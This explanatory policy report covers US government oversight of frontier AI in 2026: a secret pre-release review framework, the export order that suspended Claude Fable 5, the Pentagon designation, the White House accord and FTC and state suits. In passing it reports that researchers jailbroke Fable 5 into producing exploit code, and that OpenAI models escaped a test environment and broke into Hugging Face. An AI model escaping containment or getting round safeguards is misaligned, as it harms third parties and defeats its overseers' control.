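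Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the final version for its "voluntary and phased approach", TechTarget reported.

### The framework nobody has published

A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August the White House went over the framework with a larger group. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies as present, and Nolan adds Google.

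It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini, writing that day, called the document a draft and wasn't sure it was final. Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have published a list of participants or a signed text, so the reported agreement may mean only that no company objected at the meeting.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who had heard about the meeting. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It apparently also includes an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Neither limit is in the executive order, whose scope depends on cyber capability alone. Officials may have reasoned that reviewing a model is less useful when nobody can recall it after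 release, though one could equally argue that this makes a review before release more important.

Excluding open models spares their developers a review, but Nolan found that some of these developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, though their developers were unlikely to submit them to the NSA voluntarily.

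During the review, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, taking part could slow a company's research and coding even if it never postpones a launch, because developers use their unreleased models for that work. The limit could also make people safer during those weeks, since one of the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 was unreleased.

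Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then examine roughly what customers will get, whereas results from an early version might be out of date by launch. But the developer would also have the least time to deal with a serious finding. Anthropic's 2025 redesign, by contrast, resulted from testing during development.

The framework's secrecy has led to a lawsuit. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and quoted an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and terms, and on 1 September it sued them under the Freedom of Information Act. It is not asking for the classified thresholds. There appears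 to have been no ruling by early December.

In September, more than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the White House to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the largest developers, which have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source companies, most of which have not. A small company that hasn't read the terms can't easily decide whether to join the process.

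The White House does not appear to have released the framework since then, so officials could have revised it without outsiders noticing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a separate document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page promise of internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, and as a step away from government scrutiny and towards self-policing.

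### Which models went through the review

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the family that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, more than three weeks before the framework was complete. It therefore can't have gone through the finished process, although Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the launch. Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said on 21 July it had given to the government before release, can't have gone through it either. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so these earlier reviews may have been much like the later ones.

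GPT-5.6 may also be the most likely example of a delayed launch. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its most advanced models to partners that officials had vetted. If that is true and the agreement covered GPT-5.6, the public may have waited up to about two weeks longer than the partners. But the complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff thinks it is true but can't yet prove it. Nobody has shown what launch date OpenAI originally planned. Even on Protect Democracy's account, OpenAI negotiated the limit, so the executive order wouldn't have forced it to wait.

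OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September, when the framework was ready for use. It is unclear whether the model went through the review or whether the review changed its launch date.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest example of a release like the one the order describes. Google announced the model on 30 September, released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The timing doesn't quite match the order, because the experts seem to have got the model while the government's access was still being arranged or under way, rather than up to 30 days after the government got it. Google may have followed the framework loosely or made its own arrangement with officials.

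Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google would release the model more widely only after it finished testing with US agencies and its partners. If Google meant that as a firm condition, it chose to wait for government testers although no law required it to. Arab News reported only that Google would gather feedback from testers before making the model widely available. In either case, Google had its own reason for a slow release, which was the risk that hackers would misuse the model. Google also announced no date for the wider launch, so it is impossible to say whether the government's review delayed it.

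## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from letting any foreign national use the model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened the model's safeguards and made promises about future releases. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

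### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, and they are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. They spent thousands of hours in total, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours the governments contributed. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

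Accounts differ on what officials thought of the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to the company as claiming that the government had approved it. Lawfare repeats an official's statement to Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its new models but that the company declined. Both could be true, because the officials who tested the model and those who wanted a delay may have worked for different agencies. An approval would have had no clear legal effect, since no US agency licenses frontier models.

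| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive reportedly calls the treasury secretary about the models' safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
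| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter of 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

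Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 under restriction, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That sequence makes some sense, because officials knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5 but could not know who would use a public model like Fable 5.

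Mayer Brown also quotes an announcement made the same day by another developer, evidently OpenAI, that it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. This supports part of what Protect Democracy alleged about GPT-5.6 in its lawsuit. It also shows that officials could get a staged release by asking, though OpenAI had just seen the export-control order take Claude Fable 5 off the market.

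### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour that had alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which affects ordinary programmers.

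According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only the company's word for this. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the same safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane summarises as detecting and dealing with security risks, working with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside the testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks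 and to set aside computing power for government testing and research.

Neither list includes a promise to delay a launch until the testers finish, or to follow their recommendations. The full terms have not been published, so such a promise could exist. But as far as outsiders can tell, the most severe measure the government has ever taken against an AI model gained it better access but no right to make Anthropic delay a launch.

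Anthropic now has much more to lose if it breaks its commitments. In the same letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Losing a flagship model worldwide would cost far more than any damages a court would award for breaking a testing agreement. The reservation is also one-sided, because "should circumstances change" lets Commerce act even if Anthropic keeps every promise. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for a new restriction and provides no notice, hearing or appeal.

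Commerce would still need a reason connected to exports to reimpose the requirement. It couldn't lawfully do so just because Anthropic had been slow to supply computing power, for instance, but it could probably describe a broken security promise as a new export risk without much difficulty.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides accept that someone got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has confirmed that researchers at Amazon did it, and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

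Amazon's contact with the government is less certain. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn that Mythos and Fable could be jailbroken. Amazon told reporters that it does not discuss its security conversations with governments. In July, a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, about Jassy's role. Kessler declined to confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

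Anthropic called the bypass narrow on the day of the order and has since published tests to support that. It says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. In its view, the researchers got Fable 5 to answer only borderline requests that it normally refuses out of caution, as a "safety margin", and none of these required a Mythos-class model.

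*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a 13 June post in which David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the administration's side. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Sacks considered the bypass clearly serious because it made a cyberweapon usable. He wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once the company fixed the flaw.

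These accounts conflict on two points. The public evidence is better on the first, how dangerous the bypass was, and it favours Anthropic, though officials may hold classified evidence. The danger depends mainly on whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic has named the models it tested, so a sceptic with the Amazon report could check its claim, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Many of the signatories work for companies that want to use such models, so the letter is weaker evidence than the tests.

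Whether Anthropic refused to act is much less clear. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was to do nothing because the issue wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. One plausible reading is that the company declined to withdraw the model, disputed that the flaw was serious and asked for proof, and that officials took all of this as a refusal.

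Concern about Chinese access to Mythos may also have contributed to the order. Axios reported that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had not needed the threat to revoke its access. Semafor's source said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

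The earlier dispute with the Pentagon made this harder to sort out. Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually BIS publishes a rule that lists an item, and exporters then apply for licences where the rule requires them.

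BIS can also write privately to one company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic was new because it covered every foreign national in the world.

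Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown identifies from the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he saw such a risk, according to Reuters. That is the legal finding the regulation requires, but he did not explain what facts it rested on.

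The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law treats that as an export to Canada. The rule does not cover sharing with US citizens or permanent residents.

The points above come from the letter or the regulations. Lawyers have had to infer the rest, especially how someone who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. Lutnick's letter treats access to the model as a transfer of it, without explaining why.

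Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Under section 4819 of Title 50, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach more than $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can impose them without proving that the company meant to break the rule. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether.

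A company has few ways to fight such an order in court. People usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that skipped a required step, but Section 4821 exempts export-control decisions from that review. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted completely outside their statutory powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared that last argument to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

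These limits probably explain why Anthropic negotiated. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) suggests that cooperation may get companies a faster and better result than litigation. At the invented figure of $5 million a day used in the earlier examples, 18 days without the model would cost $90 million, and a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer. Anthropic, recently valued at more than $900 billion, had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to fight the government over its main product. A legally doubtful order can therefore be very effective if obeying it costs the company less than waiting for a court to rule.

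### How a nationality rule became a recall

On paper, the order let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but in practice it could not do so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a French engineer working in Chicago counted as a foreign person and an American travelling in France did not.

Much of Anthropic's business made the problem worse, because other companies build Claude into their own products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic would see a request from a customer's software but might not know whether the person behind it was a citizen. National Law Review notes that the requirement could extend to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to a restricted model.

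Anthropic would have had 90 minutes to build an identity check, and even a good one would have left a serious risk. If, to use invented figures, a million foreign nationals had tried to use Fable 5 and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have given a restricted model to 1,000 people. At $300,000 each, the civil penalties could have reached $300 million.

A similar order might have less effect next time. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. With verified records for enough customers, it could respond by cutting off foreign nationals and keeping the model available to Americans. That would be closer to the purpose of export law, and would also show that Commerce does not have a general power to stop a domestic release.

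### Does hosted access count as an export?

For years BIS itself held that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It took this position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The vote suggests that BIS did not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

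Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed case against the order. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. If answers can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, access looks more like a transfer of the technology. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule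 expressly excludes finished programs.

Rozenshtein offers the government another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so a model's answer might itself be controlled technology. This argument seems to better match the fear that led officials to act, but it would justify restricting only dangerous answers. To support a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is the point the parties disputed.

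Lawyers disagreed about whether the order stretched export-control law. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual support to the fear about foreign military intelligence.

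But the provision about military intelligence names particular countries, while the order applied equally to a Russian officer and a Canadian paralegal. Officials could respond that a Russian agency can open an account through someone in Canada, but they don't appear to have made that argument.

The legal case for the order was strongest when applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees who handle model weights, since the weights are the technology itself. It was weakest when applied to ordinary users, whom the order mainly affected. Rozenshtein also warns that excluding foreign staff might have kept out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

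### Free speech and fair process

Export regulations don't cover material that is already published, partly to protect free access to information. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exception because it had made Fable 5 so widely available. The exception doesn't fit perfectly, since Anthropic gave the public access to the model without publishing the model itself. But Commerce would have trouble using that point, because it would have to argue that letting one foreigner use Fable 5 releases the model, while letting the whole public use it doesn't publish it.

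Legion, the customer that sued, relied partly on a similar protection for "informational materials" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It also argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion has staff in Canada who lost access to a model its platform depended on. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to the title of a Law360 article in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court seems to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

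A separate complaint concerns process and does not depend on any theory of exports or speech. Anthropic received no written evidence or hearing and had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce acted without a judge's approval, which some proposals in Congress would require. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, whether other models could do the same things, and what the company had to do to get the order lifted.

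They also asked whether Commerce had followed the steps that section 4817 requires before controlling an emerging technology. This is a strong point. The section lists a notice to a single person as an example of an interim control, which helps Commerce, but it applies to technologies that several departments have identified together through a process that includes public comment.

Kessler answered some of these objections before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and maintained that an "is informed" letter does not need one. He also said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. That reply would be more convincing if Commerce had published CAISI's assessment, particularly since Anthropic reports that CAISI thought well of the safeguards.

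A congressman also asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, since the review in the June executive order is voluntary. Kessler replied that developers who stayed outside the review could now expect BIS to use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, S&P Global reported. He was openly presenting export controls as the consequence of staying out, and the order's no-licensing clause does not prevent BIS from using them this way.

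The export-control order is weaker as a threat because Commerce stopped Fable 5 even though Anthropic had given the government access to it before launch. Administration officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order, but they did not explain how it could have violated a voluntary process that was still two months from completion. A developer could reasonably conclude that testing with the government lowers the risk of a recall but falls far short of eliminating it.

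Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei argued that officials should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company repeated this in its statement of 12 June and called for a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

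Three months before the export order, the Pentagon used a different power to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says It Has No Choice But to Fight Pentagon in Court* (2026) reported that Anthropic received the formal notice on 5 March 2026. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The cover of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) identifies the notice as one under section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code. This section lets an agency head exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases, including as a subcontractor, because of a risk that someone will use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. Congress evidently had hidden back doors in mind, but the notice was a response to Anthropic's open refusal of certain uses, which does not resemble covert sabotage.

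A designation affects what the government and its contractors buy. Federal agencies moved to restrict or end Anthropic's part in government contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Anthropic's supply chain designation*. Private companies with a lot of defence work may also drop a designated supplier as a precaution. But the section does not let the government stop a product from reaching the public, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the designation was still in dispute.

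The litigation went to two courts, partly because the law requires challenges to section 4713 notices to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. A district court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. *One Government, Two Voices* (Lee and Ramsden, 2026) reports that the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and scheduled argument for 19 May. These early rulings did not settle whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully. In July, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the litigation as ongoing and expected decisions in late summer or autumn.

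Anthropic has a clearer free-speech argument against the designation than it had against the Fable 5 export order, because it can claim that the government punished it for a position it took in public. The export order was at least based on a reported security flaw. Schwartz explains in *BCLP files amicus brief in support of Anthropic's First Amendment rights* that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation made the free-speech argument in a supporting brief and also argued that the designation ignores the plain meaning of the statute.

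### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might use it to make a developer supply a model to the military, or to direct scarce computing power elsewhere. Using the allocation power to forbid a release would stretch the Act much further, since the law is meant to get things made and delivered, and no administration appears to have tried this on an AI model. The Act also lets officials demand information, which could help them decide whether to restrict a model under another law.

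According to the Harvard essay, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is an even weaker basis for the Fable 5 order than export law. The Act does avoid the argument over whether access is an export, because once a president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can block many dealings with foreigners. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act forbids controls on informational materials, which may well include a model's answers. It also requires a foreign interest in the transaction, so a president could perhaps use it to cut off users in particular countries, but not to stop an American company offering a model to Americans.

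## When a developer's own safety promise can be enforced in the United States

A developer that publishes a safety promise and breaks it can face a fine or a lawsuit, even if no government body could have ordered it to delay the model. California's SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. Federal law also forbids companies from misleading customers about safety. But these laws mostly apply after a model is launched, and none of the three requires a developer to let a government test its model.

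A promise to the public is rarely a contract, because the public gives nothing in return. So its legal force depends almost entirely on laws like these.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft nonetheless has a testing agreement with CAISI, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have announced no such agreement.

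Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) summarises the four layers of control in the one-page text. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

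The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is the nearest the accord comes to a promise to act on test findings, but it sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the company to keep the model off the market in the meantime. The auditor also only has to check whether the controls work as intended, and they could all do so on a model that should not be released.

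The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also has no penalties. When reporters asked Trump whether it was binding, he said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. These dates make the accord easier to check, because it is easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by a deadline than whether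 it has "robust internal controls".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared rule on when to withhold a model would probably carry the most antitrust risk, because competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting supply. The signatories may therefore find it safer to agree on how to audit a model than on when to withhold one.

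The administration has also made at least one demand beyond the accord. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, Axios reported, without identifying a statute behind it. The group can't bind companies on its own authority, but its members run agencies that can. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

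### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to host embedded outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same month to match the commitment.

An evaluator who works inside a company could see test results as they arrive and notice if managers were about to ignore one. This would be much harder for CAISI's testers, who may get a nearly finished model for a few weeks. But a company's promise to host an evaluator covers access and does not oblige the company to follow the evaluator's advice.

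Much would depend on the developer's contract with the evaluator. If the contract let the evaluator report serious disagreements to the government or the public, the developer would find it harder to release a model over the evaluator's objection. Under a strict confidentiality clause, the evaluator might see the developer break its own rules and be unable to tell anyone. The public usually couldn't enforce the contract because it isn't a party to it.

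### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a deception case has three elements:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's choices.

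The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Whether a safety promise can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. If a company claims to "take safety seriously", a judge would probably treat this as puffery, the vague praise that sellers give their own products. If it promises never to release a model that its testers rate above level 3 for biological risk, the FTC can compare the promise with what happened. Many safety promises fall in between, such as a commitment to "appropriate safeguards". A company can nearly always argue that the safeguards it chose were appropriate.

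Promises about the future raise a further problem, because a company can mean a promise when it makes it and later change its mind. The FTC has dealt with this in privacy cases by looking at what customers currently believe. If a company stops keeping a promise but leaves it on its website, customers who read it are misled about the current product.

Materiality could also be difficult to prove. The law generally presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, but a developer could try to rebut that presumption. Someone who buys a coding assistant may not care what limits the company sets on pathogen risks, and most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not customers. Section 5's separate ban on unfair practices may fit this danger better. It covers conduct that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't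 outweigh it. The FTC wouldn't need to show that the developer broke a promise, but it would have to show that the injury was likely.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order against the practice and can seek civil penalties, currently more than $50,000 per violation, if the company later breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated it. The Supreme Court also limited the FTC's power to recover customers' money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

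The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction, but the most natural injunction in a deception case would stop the misleading claim. The developer could then comply by deleting the promise, without taking the model off sale.

Some FTC settlements have gone further and restricted the product itself. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete models it had built with users' photos after allegedly misleading those users. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, so neither case shows that a court would order an unwilling developer to withdraw a frontier model.

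Arnold & Porter notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a public company if its departure from a public commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. Investors may care more than customers about a broken safety promise, because an incident or a recall could wipe out much of a company's value.

### The FTC investigation and the state lawsuits

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

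Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. A person familiar with them told Axios that each is more than 50 pages long and asks about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. It does not appear to have brought a case against either company by early December.

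On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (Mint, 2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Arkansas also seeks limits on advanced testing and self-improving models, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026).

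These cases mostly concern harm to users, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen if a developer ignored a finding about biological weapons. They do show that state officials will treat a general safety claim as something a court can test. New attorneys general may also take over the suits, since Democrats won that office in Iowa and Kansas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

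California's own suit, filed on 16 November, deals more directly with testing. It concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

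Bonta's claims are for public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business conduct. He did not have to rely on SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, though it had been in force for months before the attack. One likely reason he chose the Unfair Competition Law is that it lets a judge issue an injunction, while SB 53's own remedy is a fine.

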